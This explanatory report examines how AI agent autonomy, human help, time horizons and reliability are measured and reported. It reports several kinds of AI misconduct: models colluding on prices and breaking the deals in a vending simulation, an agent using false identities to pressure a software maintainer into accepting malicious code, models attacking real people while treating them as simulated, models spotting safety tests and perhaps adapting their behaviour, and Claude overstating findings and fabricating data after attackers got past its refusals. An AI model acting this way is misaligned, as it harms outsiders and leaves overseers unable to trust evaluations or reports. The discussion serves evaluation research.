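Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a newer version of the simulation that averages each model's score over five runs, which makes models easier to compare than a single real shop does. The simulation also revealed a problem that was unlikely to appear in the office shop, which had no AI-run competitor. In the August test, three models ran competing machines and could email one another under pseudonyms. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition*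 (2026). Distill Intelligence, a news aggregator, reports that Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in most of its runs.

Other failures appeared only with real customers. Employees goaded the office agent into selling metal cubes at a loss, and at one point it claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer. Anthropic concluded after the first phase that it "would not hire" the agent. In the second phase, customers passed off one of their own as the new chief executive, a kind of deception that a simulation of stock and pricing leaves out.

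PYMNTS's *AI Agents Do Well in Simulations, Falter in Real-World Shopkeeping Test* concluded that, in general, agents can outperform humans in simulations but do much worse when they meet unpredictable human behaviour. The shop results fit this conclusion but are not a clean test of it, because the August simulation used much newer models than the first office shop, and the agents played a different game for a different length of time. The second phase also went better with the same kind of customers, so the customers can't explain all of the earlier losses. A fairer comparison would run the same model and harness in both settings for the same period. Researchers could then add simulated customers who bargain and make false claims, and check whether the simulation predicts the real results better.

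Real customers can be unrepresentative too, and the result of a live trial depends on them as well as on the agent. By August 2025, Andon Labs had installed seven vending machines, all in the offices of AI companies and related firms, according to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). People who work there know how language models behave and may enjoy testing them. Customers at a hospital might put less pressure on the agent, or pressure it in ways that nobody at an AI company would think of.

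In open operation, even scoring an agent can be hard. Vending-Bench ranks agents by the money they have at the end. Distill Intelligence records that the Stockholm agent lost money on an event it hosted for exposure. A human manager might have made the same choice. Whether it was a mistake depends on what the event brought in later, which is difficult to measure without a second café for comparison.

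### Tests that reached real people

Some tests let agents reach outsiders, unlike the first office shop, where the email tool was simulated. On 28 July 2026, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving its research systems during a cyber evaluation. The agents were meant to solve challenges on simulated networks, but AISI had also given them open internet access to download tools. AISI's *Incident Report* found that in 10 of 122 runs, agents took unauthorised actions aimed at real people and organisations.

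In the most serious case, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to pressure one of its maintainers to approve it. The maintainer refused. AISI stopped the runs within about an hour of discovering the activity, and its investigation has found no resulting harm.

AISI had allowed the agents internet access, so they did not escape from the sandbox. A report that the test "took place in a sandbox" would therefore have been accurate but badly misleading. A better report would list everything the agents could reach, including systems they had no reason to use, and state whether anyone was watching the run as it happened. AISI had no monitoring designed for the evaluation, so it was general security monitoring that raised the alarm.

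The overall figure of 8% of runs also does not show how the seven models AISI tested differed. Nine of the affected runs were among Mythos 5's 43, and one was among GPT-5.6 Sol's 35. The runs were not independent, because one agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used, so the 21% for Mythos 5 should not be read as how often it does this. Resetting the simulated network could not remove what an earlier agent had left on the internet, so a report should state what each reset covers.

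Other conditions made the behaviour more likely. The developers' filters against cyber misuse were off, and nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, faulty instructions led the agent to believe the task had no permitted solution. But agents sometimes behaved this way even with correct instructions, so the faulty instructions only partly explain the behaviour. The incident shows that such behaviour can happen, but AISI says it can't yet estimate how likely it is elsewhere.

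OpenAI also had a boundary failure in 2026, an intrusion into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. When OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, it added that Astra had not been involved in the intrusion. This detail matters because the intrusion was recent news, and readers could easily have connected it to Astra. Reports of incidents need to name the model involved, as do reports of successes.

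In a follow-up to its own incident, AISI (2026) argues that test environments must prevent harm even if the models behave unexpectedly. It now requires a specific reason for giving agents internet access and is introducing monitoring that can block actions during a run. These controls make tests less realistic. The models in the Zero Energy runs lacked the internet access a human attacker would have, so safer testing may understate what a model could do in the real world.

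### Models that suspect a test

AISI investigated why Mythos 5 had targeted real people and found that the model often reasoned that these people were part of the simulation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) describe its justifications for this as invalid in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They recreated the evaluation in simulation and found that the model frequently attacked even in situations where, asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other developers.

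The opposite problem is a model that behaves well because it suspects it is being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes an alignment test, which checks whether a model acts as intended. A pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in such a test in 96% of cases. OpenAI has also found that its newer models can often tell when they are being tested, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026).

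A model can consider the possibility that it is being tested without believing it, and even a model that believes it may not change its behaviour. Evaluators could compare runs in which the model raised the possibility with runs in which it did not, but at a rate of 96%, only about 20 of 500 runs would not mention it. In some of those 20, the model might still have suspected a test without writing it down. Making the test more realistic may help more. AIAIAI.FYI notes that inconsistent data or tool responses can reveal that a task is a test.

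This uncertainty has already led Anthropic and AISI to disagree about why newer models behaved better, although both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they tested after the July incident. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes the two explanations as improved training and the models' awareness of being evaluated. An improvement from training should carry over to ordinary use, but one that depends on awareness of the evaluation may not.

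A model's suspicion that it is being tested matters less for claims about what it can do. If it suspects a test and still takes control of a network, it has shown that it can. A failure is harder to interpret, because the model might have held back. For claims about how a model will behave, good conduct under suspicion is weak evidence, while bad conduct is much stronger evidence. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators take bad conduct seriously even when the model reasons that nothing is real. The model can be wrong about that, as it was in July, when it took real people for part of a simulation.

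## Counting what humans contributed

The claim that an agent was "90% autonomous" is incomplete without a denominator. The 90% could be a share of the actions, the decisions, the working time or the stages completed without help, and these shares can differ widely within a single run.

In a hypothetical run of 1,000 actions, an agent performs 995 and a person performs the other five, each of which is a decision about whether or how to continue. The agent's share of the work is 99.5% if measured by actions, but zero if measured by the decisions the run needed to continue. The harness waits for the person's answer at each of those five points, so the run may stop if any one answer is missing.

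The 99.5% also depends on how finely the harness logs actions. If it recorded every file the agent opened as a separate action, the same run might contain 10,000 actions and the agent's share would be 99.95%, even though the person did the same amount. In long projects with many agents, the percentage can approach 100% for this reason alone.

The content of the five decisions matters more than their number. Suppose the agent asked for permission each time and the person always said yes. An automatic yes would have worked just as well, so the person supplied authority but no knowledge. Now suppose each decision was a choice between two routes, only one of which could succeed. An agent that guessed would get all five right about 3% of the time (1 in 32). Both runs are 99.5% autonomous when measured by share of actions. Evaluators could tell them apart by repeating the run with automatic approvals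 or random choices in place of the person's answers.

An agent's measured share of the work depends heavily on what is counted. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions (what to do) but only 20% of the execution decisions (how to do it). A typical session had about four prompts from the user, each leading to around ten actions by Claude. If each prompt and each action counts as one step, Claude took roughly 40 of 44 steps, or 91%. Someone could therefore describe an ordinary supervised coding session as "90% autonomous" even though a person made most of the decisions about what to do. The shares of decisions are approximate because a model estimated them from the transcripts.

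### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it named GTG-1002 had used Claude Code to attack roughly 30 organisations and broken into a handful of them. Anthropic judged with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group. Most coverage repeated a figure of 80 to 90%, but Anthropic had used it to describe different things in different places.

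Anthropic's full report, *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), credits the AI with 80 to 90% of "tactical operations" but estimates the human share as 10 to 20% of "total effort", which is a different denominator. If people did 10 to 20% of the tactical work and nearly all of the strategic work, their share of the total should be higher than 10 to 20%, unless the strategy took almost no effort. Anthropic's shorter accompanying summary drops the word "tactical" and credits the AI with 80 to 90% "of the campaign". It adds that people were needed at "perhaps 4-6 critical decision points" in each campaign.

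Anthropic does not define an operation or a unit of effort. It based the estimate on the speed, volume and pattern of requests. Two examples in the full report allow a rough calculation by time instead. In one, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes. In the other, Claude worked for two to six hours and the operator for five to twenty minutes. If the shorter times are paired with each other, and the longer times with each other, Claude did about 95 to 97% of the work by time, although it had no share of the critical decision points.

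By Anthropic's account, people intervened rarely but controlled every escalation, and the company did not claim that the campaign was fully autonomous. People chose the targets, approved the move from reconnaissance to attack, authorised the use of stolen login details and decided which data to take. They also had to get past Claude's refusals and build the software that ran the campaign. That software tracked progress and moved the campaign from one stage to the next, so part of the coordination came from neither the model nor a person at the keyboard.

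Anthropic also admitted that Claude frequently overstated its findings and occasionally fabricated data. Claude reported login details that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries. The attackers therefore had to check its results carefully, which Anthropic called an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. A count of four to six decisions does not measure the work this checking took. In the two examples, the operator reviewed hours of Claude's work within minutes, so the checking may have been quick or incomplete, or the attackers may have done more of it elsewhere.

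Outside researchers doubted the account for several reasons. In Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025), the security specialist Dan Tentler refused to believe that attackers could get so much cooperation from models when other users could not. The article also cited the low success rate, and the researcher Kevin Beaumont said the attackers had not invented anything new. In SC Media's *Anthropic’s AI disclosure*, Mike Bell, founder of the security company Suzu Labs, said the account lacked technical indicators for others to analyse, statements from affected organisations and government confirmation of who was responsible. He added that these gaps did not make the claims false.

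Novelty and success have little to do with the human share, because an agent can carry out a familiar attack without help and still fail. Tentler's doubt was reasonable at the time but is weaker now that newer models have taken over simulated company networks unaided, though their success does not show how much of the work people did in 2025. The most serious objection is the missing evidence, without which nobody outside Anthropic can recalculate the 80 to 90% figure. Even Anthropic may have been unable to measure the whole campaign, because it could see only how the attackers used Claude. Any planning or manual work they did elsewhere would be missing from the total used to calculate the percentage.

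Anthropic's summary lists two edits, both made the day after publication. One added a link to the full report, and the other corrected the peak request rate from "thousands of requests per second" to thousands of requests, "often multiple per second". Bell's column repeats the uncorrected rate. Neither edit addresses the objection about evidence or changes the 80 to 90% figure. Readers need the same missing details to judge JadePuffer, a disputed case of AI-run ransomware.

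### Which contributions to record

| Contribution | Example | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the goal | The attackers chose GTG-1002's targets | The exact instruction and who chose the task |
| Building the harness | They also built the software that ran the campaign | Whether anyone wrote or changed it for this task |
| Supplying access | A setup error gave the models extra access in Zero Energy | Credentials, tools, data and money, and when the agent got them |
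| Approving | A person checked the office shop's purchases | Number of requests and refusals, and what happens without an answer |
| Correcting | Anthropic's staff stepped in over the onion contract | What the person changed or told the agent |
| Selecting among outputs | OpenAI's staff chose among answers to mathematics problems | Number of outputs produced and discarded, and who chose |
| Checking the result | Mathematicians graded an agent's proofs | Who checked, and whether the agent learned the outcome |

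The first three contributions usually come before the run, so they do not count against end-to-end autonomy. They still belong in the report, because a harness written for a particular problem can contain much of the solution. Changing the harness or supplying a new password during the run counts as an intervention.

Selection is easy to overlook because the person may never send the agent a message. InfoQ (2026) reports that OpenAI had people evaluate several outputs and select the best in a mathematics challenge. According to the same report, OpenAI first announced solutions to six of the ten problems and later revised this to five. Selection can greatly increase the success rate. If an agent solves a problem in 20% of independent attempts, an expert who can recognise a correct answer will find at least one among eight attempts 83% of the time.

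Checking an agent's answers can involve just as much hidden work. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind ran its agent Aletheia on 700 of the mathematician Paul Erdős's problems that a public database listed as open. The agent returned 212 answers as potentially correct. Mathematicians could grade 200 of them and found 137 fundamentally flawed and 63 technically correct. Only 13 of the 63 answered the question Erdős had intended, and some of those solutions were already in the literature. The agent produced all 13, but without the mathematicians there would have been no reliable way to find them among the 212. The test dates from December 2025 and is weak evidence about current models, but a report on a newer agent should give the same kinds of counts.

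### Help available, used and needed

A report should record both the human help available to an agent and the help it used. When security experts supervised GPT-6 Astra's search for unknown software flaws, OpenAI's rules meant that their help with the task was neither available nor used, although somebody could have stopped the agent. In another test, an agent might be free to ask an expert questions but never do so. The option of asking can still change what the agent does, because it may stop at a difficulty it could have overcome.

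An agent may also receive help it did not need, so a log of interventions does not show how much help was necessary. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) proposes an "assisted evaluation" to measure this. A standby user, either a person or another agent, gives no help in the first round. If the agent falls short of a chosen success rate, the user gives approvals in the next round, then advice, and becomes more involved each round until the agent reaches that rate. The result is the lowest level of user involvement at which the agent reached it.

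The method needs enough attempts in each round. Say an agent has a 30% chance of success on each attempt, and approvals make no difference. If it gets one attempt without help and another with approvals, it has a 51% chance of succeeding at least once. If it fails the first and succeeds on the second, the approvals could look necessary when the agent had only been unlucky in the first round.

A person can also keep a run going without contributing any ideas. Anthropic describes how an unreleased Claude model found a new lower bound related to the Riemann zeta function. Jarred Sumner, a staff member who is not a mathematician, asked it to try the Riemann hypothesis. Claude generated and tried 650 ideas, none of which worked. Sumner asked it to try again, and it then coordinated about 60 subordinate agents for a day and a half. Anthropic reports that Sumner's input was mostly encouragement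 such as "keep going", which seemed to help Claude overcome its initial scepticism about making progress. He supplied almost no mathematics, but without him the work might have ended after the first 650 ideas. Having a harness send the same messages automatically would be a good test of whether the agent needed a person.

### Ways to measure human help

Feng, McDonald and Zhang also define five levels of autonomy by the role of the user.

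| Level | Role of the user | What the user does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plans and directs the work; the agent helps on request |
| 2 | Collaborator | Plans and works alongside the agent, and can take over |
| 3 | Consultant | Gives advice and preferences while the agent leads |
| 4 | Approver | Resolves blockers, supplies credentials and approves consequential actions |
| 5 | Observer | Watches, with an emergency off-switch as the only control |

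The levels describe how a developer has designed an agent to work with its user. They do not measure skill, so a developer could run the same model at any of the five. GTG-1002 fits the fourth level best because its operators mainly approved consequential steps. That label describes the campaign better than "80 to 90% autonomous" because it specifies the operators' role.

But a level is a poor measure of risk. Feng, McDonald and Zhang point out that a level 5 agent that can earn money alone and a level 4 agent that needs a single simple approval to do so pose similar risks. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) has adopted the five levels and calls for more rigorous controls at the higher ones, so it could treat these two agents differently.

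Reports also need to name the scale they use, because the same level number can mean different things on different scales. The survey *Defining AI Agents* (2026) includes an earlier scale by Morris and colleagues on which the AI is an equal collaborator at level 3. On the scale of Feng, McDonald and Zhang, the agent leads at level 3 and the user advises.

Google DeepMind used a more exact measure in its 2024 tests of dangerous capabilities. When an agent could not finish a task alone, the researchers estimated how much information an expert had to supply for it to succeed, measured in "expert bits". Choosing between two equally likely options supplies one bit, and choosing among eight supplies three. The models in those tests are now old, but the measure still distinguishes the two versions of the invented run, because five choices between two equally plausible routes supply five bits and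 five approvals that everyone expected supply almost none.

Expert bits measure the knowledge that people contribute, but they don't always show how much a run depends on those people. Sumner's encouragement would count for almost no bits, and so would a routine approval, even if an attack could not proceed without it. A report could give both the number of bits and the number of points where the run would have stopped without human input.

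Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) studied ordinary use instead of tests. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of human interventions in a Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while success on the most challenging tasks doubled. Among users generally, those with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude act without approvals in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for those with around 750. But experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. (A turn is the work Claude does between starting and stopping.) Experienced users seem to have replaced approval in advance with watching and stepping in, so anyone counting only approvals would have thought they had stopped supervising.

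The reasons for stopping matter too. In 32% of interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or corrections, but in 7% they had received enough help to continue by themselves. Claude also stopped on its own, most often to offer a choice between approaches (35%). On complex tasks, it asked for clarification more often than people interrupted it, so a count of interruptions alone would miss more than half of these exchanges.

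Anthropic also studied actions by agents built on its models outside Claude Code, and estimated that a person was involved in some way in 73% of them. This is an upper bound on the involvement Anthropic could see, because the model that classified the actions sometimes labeled them as involving a person when they did not. But people may also have reviewed the work later, in systems Anthropic could not see.

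A count of human interventions can become a public score, as it did for driverless cars. For years, California required companies testing these cars to report how far the cars drove and how often they "disengaged", meaning the self-driving system switched off or the test driver took over because of a failure or for safety. Journalists used the reports to rank companies by miles per disengagement.

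The measure had well-known faults. Companies differed in which takeovers they counted. A mile on a quiet suburban road counted the same as a mile in a crowded city centre, so a company could improve its figure by choosing easier routes. A cautious driver who took over early made the car look worse, and the figure did not show whether a crash would have followed if the driver had waited. Counting interventions per session has the same faults. An agent's figure improves if its users give it easier work or stop watching it, so a report should describe, alongside the count, the tasks and the supervisors' instructions.

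### Two announcements of AI mathematics

In late 2026, Anthropic and Google DeepMind announced major mathematical results with very different accounts of human help. Anthropic's was a faster algorithm for 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some setting of on-off switches satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three switches. The algorithm refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which held that the time needed must grow exponentially with the number of switches. According to Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found the "core algorithm" with 14 million tokens of output and "no human input". Researchers then worked with Claude to improve the presentation.

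"No human input" presumably leaves out the instruction that started the work. The published statement of the result's origin does not include that instruction, but the wording of the instruction matters. Telling a model to refute the hypothesis, rather than asking whether it is true, reveals which side to work on. If both answers seemed equally likely beforehand, that information counts as one expert bit. The statement also doesn't specify which parts of the paper lie outside the "core", whether anyone built a harness for the problem, or how many other runs and problems Anthropic tried.

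Anthropic was more open about the checking. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) quotes the paper as saying that AI models wrote the formal proof, other instances of the same models reviewed it, and AI models compared it with the printed version. The proof-checking program Lean verified the formal proof. The paper's web page is labelled "Human understanding: some parts". Few other reports make this useful disclosure.

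DeepMind's result proved one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture, which predicts statistical patterns in class groups, which measure how far unique factorisation fails in certain number systems. Radar Digital's *DeepMind claims proof of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026) reports that a system of agents called Cogentic made the discovery under the guidance of the mathematician Carlo Pagano. "Guidance" could mean anything from choosing the problem to supplying the central idea.

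The Chinese outlet 新智元's *谷歌隐藏版Gemini 4 攻破菲奖级数论难题！261页论文通过Lean验证* (2026) gives a more detailed account, based on the paper's section on collaboration. Cogentic first improved a bound that had stood for 26 years, then proved that the average in question was finite. The research team pushed it to find the exact value, and it proved that the average was 2. Pagano understood the proof well enough to extract its main idea only after this. He turned that idea into a general method and gave it back to the agents, who used it to prove further results.

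The two announcements therefore differ less than their wording suggests, because the AI seems to have found the central argument in both. Feng, Trinh and colleagues propose three levels for such work: primarily human, collaborative, and essentially autonomous, where the AI generates the core mathematics without essential human intervention. By Anthropic's account, the 3-SAT algorithm fits the last level. The first Cohen–Lenstra proof may fit it too, depending on what the team told the agents when it asked for the exact value. The later results look collaborative because Pagano's general method was essential to them.

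The difference between "no human input" and "under Pagano's guidance" could come from DeepMind including the follow-up work in its description just as easily as from Anthropic's system being more autonomous. To compare the systems, readers would need the opening instructions, every later message and the number of failed attempts.

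## Reporting duration and reliability

Reports on AI agents use "how long" for four different quantities:

- *Human time* is how long skilled people take to do the task. Time horizons use this unit.
- *Clock time* is how long the agent takes to do it.
- *Unattended run time* is the clock time during which the agent works without intervention.
- *Service period* is the calendar time over which a deployed system keeps working.

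Suppose a firm has an agent reconcile its accounts every night. A bookkeeper would need six hours for one night's work. The agent takes 50 minutes, but after 20 minutes it stops to ask which of two invoices is a duplicate, so its longest unattended stretch is 30 minutes. It does this for 90 nights, until the bank changes its file format. If someone asked how long the agent can work, the firm could truthfully answer six hours, 50 minutes, 30 minutes or 90 days.

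Multiplying these figures together is also a mistake. Ninety nights of six-hour work come to 540 hours of human time, but the agent has not done a 540-hour task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* rules out this kind of calculation by requiring a task to be a coherent unit that can't be trivially split up, so a thousand separate one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

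### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of this kind, and the procedure has five steps.

1. *Collect tasks.* The version that METR introduced in January 2026 has 228, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each is self-contained, and a program can score the result.
2. *Time people on them.* METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so times of one hour and four hours give two hours.
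3. *Run the agent.* METR makes six independent runs of each task, up to a limit on tokens and time, and human reviewers check the runs that look like cheating.
4. *Fit a curve.* A logistic regression estimates how the agent's chance of success falls as human time rises.
5. *Read off the horizon.* The 50% horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is where it crosses 80%.

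Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write METR's original curve as

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

where p is the chance of success, t is the human time, and α and β are numbers fitted for each agent. The left side is the logarithm of the odds. At 50% the odds are even and the left side is zero, so the 50% horizon is 2 to the power α/β. The slope β determines how far below it the 80% horizon lies. If each doubling of the task's length halves the odds (β of about 0.69), an agent with a 50% horizon of 10 hours has an 80% horizon of 2.5 hours, because 80% means odds of four to one and the task has to be a quarter as long.

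This calculation does not include the agent's own speed. METR states that the time horizon is not the length of time an agent can act autonomously, and adds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Zhu and Cai make the same distinction in their review, accepting a longer horizon as evidence of capability but not of durable autonomy.

METR also says that an eight-hour horizon would not mean AI could do all jobs. The people it times are new to each task, like freelance contractors, and someone who already knew the project would often be faster. Horizons differ greatly between fields. Most jobs also involve working with other people and pursuing goals that a program can't score, and the agents METR tested did worse on messier tasks.

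### The latest values and their uncertainty

In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues published METR's update, which uses much longer tasks than before. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The article doesn't give the success rate at which that length was measured. If the work week is a 50% horizon, the figure METR usually puts first, readers who take "can finish" to mean "reliably finishes" will overestimate the models.

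The human times are the weakest part of the measurement. METR lacked valid human timings for 29% of the tasks in the older set and used expert estimates instead. In the new set, most of the times are estimates, according to Faisal. Estimates are hard to avoid, since timing several professionals on a week-long task is expensive and some of them will fail it.

The older set already had few long tasks, and METR warned in May that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Cotra notes that when METR estimated a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The upper bound is more than twelve times the lower bound, a difference equal to about 13 months of progress at one doubling every 3.6 months.

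Choices in the analysis also change the estimates. In March, METR (2026) described a correction to the curve-fitting that had cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, with less effect on older models. Its switch to the larger set of tasks was more reassuring, because when METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models, the new values generally fell within the old confidence intervals.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis published on the forum LessWrong, found that the growth rate was more robust than the horizons themselves. METR treats the time a human needs for each task as exactly known. Allowing for uncertainty in those times widened the confidence intervals by 14%, and accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people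 would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. An error that multiplies all the human times by the same factor changes every horizon but not the growth rate, so "horizons are doubling every few months" is a safer claim than "this model has a 40-hour horizon".

Equal multiples of a time horizon may not represent equal progress. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks taking people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks taking two minutes. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

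### What a constant failure rate would imply

Many users need an agent that succeeds far more often than half the time, but METR does not publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would take many more tasks, and very short ones, and the answer would depend heavily on a few faulty tasks. The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a way to estimate it in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). He assumed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of the task, where the minutes are those a *person* would take. Success then declines like a radioactive substance:

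P(success) = 0.5^(t / h)

where t is the human time and h, the half-life, is the 50% horizon. To find the horizon for a success rate q, multiply h by log q / log 0.5. With a half-life of 10 hours, this gives:

| Required success rate | Longest task, in human time |
|---|---|
| 50% | 10 hours |
| 80% | 3.2 hours |
| 90% | 1.5 hours |
| 99% | 9 minutes |

Ord found that the model fitted METR's original data well, with only one number to estimate per agent. A plausible explanation is that a long task is a chain of smaller ones, and failing any of them fails the whole, so a task twice as long has twice as many chances to fail. Ord left open whether the model would hold for other kinds of task.

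METR's results for GPT-5 suggest that the assumption of a constant risk of failure per minute does not hold for individual tasks. GPT-5 had a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, so the assumption implies a success rate of roughly 40% to 63% on each task of 90 minutes to 3 hours. But GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of these tasks, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If its success rate were near 50% on every task, six runs of a task would all succeed or all fail only about 3% of the time. Much of the apparent risk per minute therefore reflects the difference between tasks the agent can do and tasks it can't.

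The nearly flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found is also hard to reconcile with a constant failure rate. With such a rate, an agent with a half-life of 10 minutes would complete 87% of two-minute tasks and only 13% of 30-minute ones.

Data from real work suggest that the constant-failure-rate model can overestimate how long a task agents can complete with high reliability. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) measured agents' performance on research tasks assigned by the company's staff. The agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026). If a typical task in that group takes three hours, a constant failure rate implies a half-life of 2.7 hours and an 80% horizon of about 52 minutes. But according to Faisal, the commentator Ramez Naam puts OpenAI's 80%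 horizon at an adjusted 16 minutes and Google's at about nine.

Differences between tasks could explain this gap too. Udinmwen gives success rates of 79% for checking on training runs and only 25% for complex coding of inference software, which runs trained models. Some tasks may fail whatever their length, because they are impossible or the agent lacks context it needs. If 15% of tasks failed this way and the rest followed Ord's model, the agent could still complete 46% of three-hour tasks, but its 80% horizon would drop to about 18 minutes.

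Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, concludes that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly exaggerate what agents can do in real research. He finds that, at 80% success, the forecasts are 33 times too high for OpenAI and 41 times too high for Google. The numbers he compares with company data are extrapolated from a different index of AI capability, not measured by METR on the same models, so part of the gap may come from the extrapolation. Even so, one would expect the forecasts to be too high, because METR's older tasks are cleaner than those OpenAI's staff assign, and OpenAI reports that its models do worse on the staff's tasks.

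The choice of curve matters even more for long tasks. With a 50% horizon of 10 hours, Ord's model predicts about a 0.1% chance of success on a 100-hour task. The logistic curve described earlier, on which doubling the task length halves the odds of success, predicts 9%. The curves are much closer at 99% success, where the horizon is nine minutes on Ord's model and six on the logistic curve. Anyone quoting a success rate for tasks much longer or shorter than those tested should name the curve used.

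### Success on every run

A shopkeeper who relies on an agent every day needs it to succeed every time. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes pass@k, the chance of at least one success in k attempts, from pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed. As k increases, pass@k rises and pass^k falls. An agent that succeeds on 70% of independent runs has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in three runs, but only a 34% chance of succeeding in all three (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7).

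An agent needs a very high success rate to complete a long sequence of tasks without a failure. For a 90% chance of getting through 30 nights without a failure, the accounts agent would have to succeed on about 99.6% of nights.

These calculations assume that every run has the same chance of success, which GPT-5's results contradict. If an agent always succeeds on a third of tasks, always fails on another third and succeeds half the time on the rest, its average success rate is 50%. It would succeed three times in a row on 37.5% of tasks, because it never fails on the easiest third, whereas multiplying the average rate gives only 12.5%. But multiplying overstates how much retries help. Ten attempts at each task would produce at least one success on about 67% of tasks, not the 99.9% that a 50% chance on every attempt implies.

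Averages can therefore understate an agent's reliability for users whose tasks it can do and overstate it for everyone else. One of Nguyen and Fithian's statistical models allows for this problem by treating repeated runs of one AI on one task as correlated. A report should give results for each task, along with the number of runs. Evaluators should also check the tasks that always fail, since Anthropic warns that no successes in a hundred attempts most often means a broken task.

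Zhu and Cai cite τ-bench, a test in which agents serve simulated customers, as evidence that an agent that sometimes completes a task can be much less reliable at completing it consistently. With real customers, failures may also cluster, because if one customer finds a way to talk an agent into a discount, others may copy it.

A perfect record also leaves some doubt about an agent's true failure rate. If that rate is f, the chance of no failures in n independent runs is (1 − f)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for f gives roughly 3/n, the highest failure rate compatible with a clean record at 95% confidence. This approximation is called the *rule of three*.

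| Runs without a failure | Failure rate could be as high as |
|---|---|
| 6 | 39% |
| 12 | 22% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The first two rows use the exact formula because the shortcut overstates the limit for small numbers. METR runs each task six times, so GPT-5 could succeed on all six runs of a task and still have a true failure rate of more than a third.

The rule also works for time. An agent that runs for 30 hours without failing might still fail once every 10 hours on average. At that rate, its chance of getting through another 30 hours would be 5%. This assumes that somebody chose the run in advance. If a developer picked the longest of many runs, the rule doesn't apply, and the run is even weaker evidence of how the next one will go.

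### Claims of runs lasting days

Developers began to advertise very long runs in 2025. When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 that September, it said the model had stayed focused on complex tasks for more than 30 hours. In November, OpenAI said GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had worked on tasks for more than 24 hours in internal evaluations. METR estimated that model's 50% horizon at about 2 hours 40 minutes.

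These figures are compatible because OpenAI reported the clock time of runs it had observed, while METR estimated how long humans take to do tasks that the model completes with 50% reliability. A run can last a day because the agent waits for slow tests or keeps rewriting its own code, and a model can occasionally succeed at tasks far above its 50% horizon. Reading "24 hours" as a time horizon would make the model look about nine times as capable as METR found it.

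In 2026 several claims involved teams of agents. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, described how 16 agents wrote a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run, over about two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions. If the agents worked constantly, the sessions averaged under three hours each. The harness started a new session whenever an old one ended, so the project's two-week duration is evidence about the harness as much as about the model's endurance.

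The two largest projects were in formal mathematics, where a team rewrites a proof so that a computer can check every step. In *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026), Anthropic reported that dozens of agents under one researcher took 11 days to write the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) announced a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups, a human proof of about 15,000 pages. Dozens of agents directed by the company's staff did the work in 24 days.

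| Claim | Figure | Quantity reported |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | More than 30 hours | Clock time |
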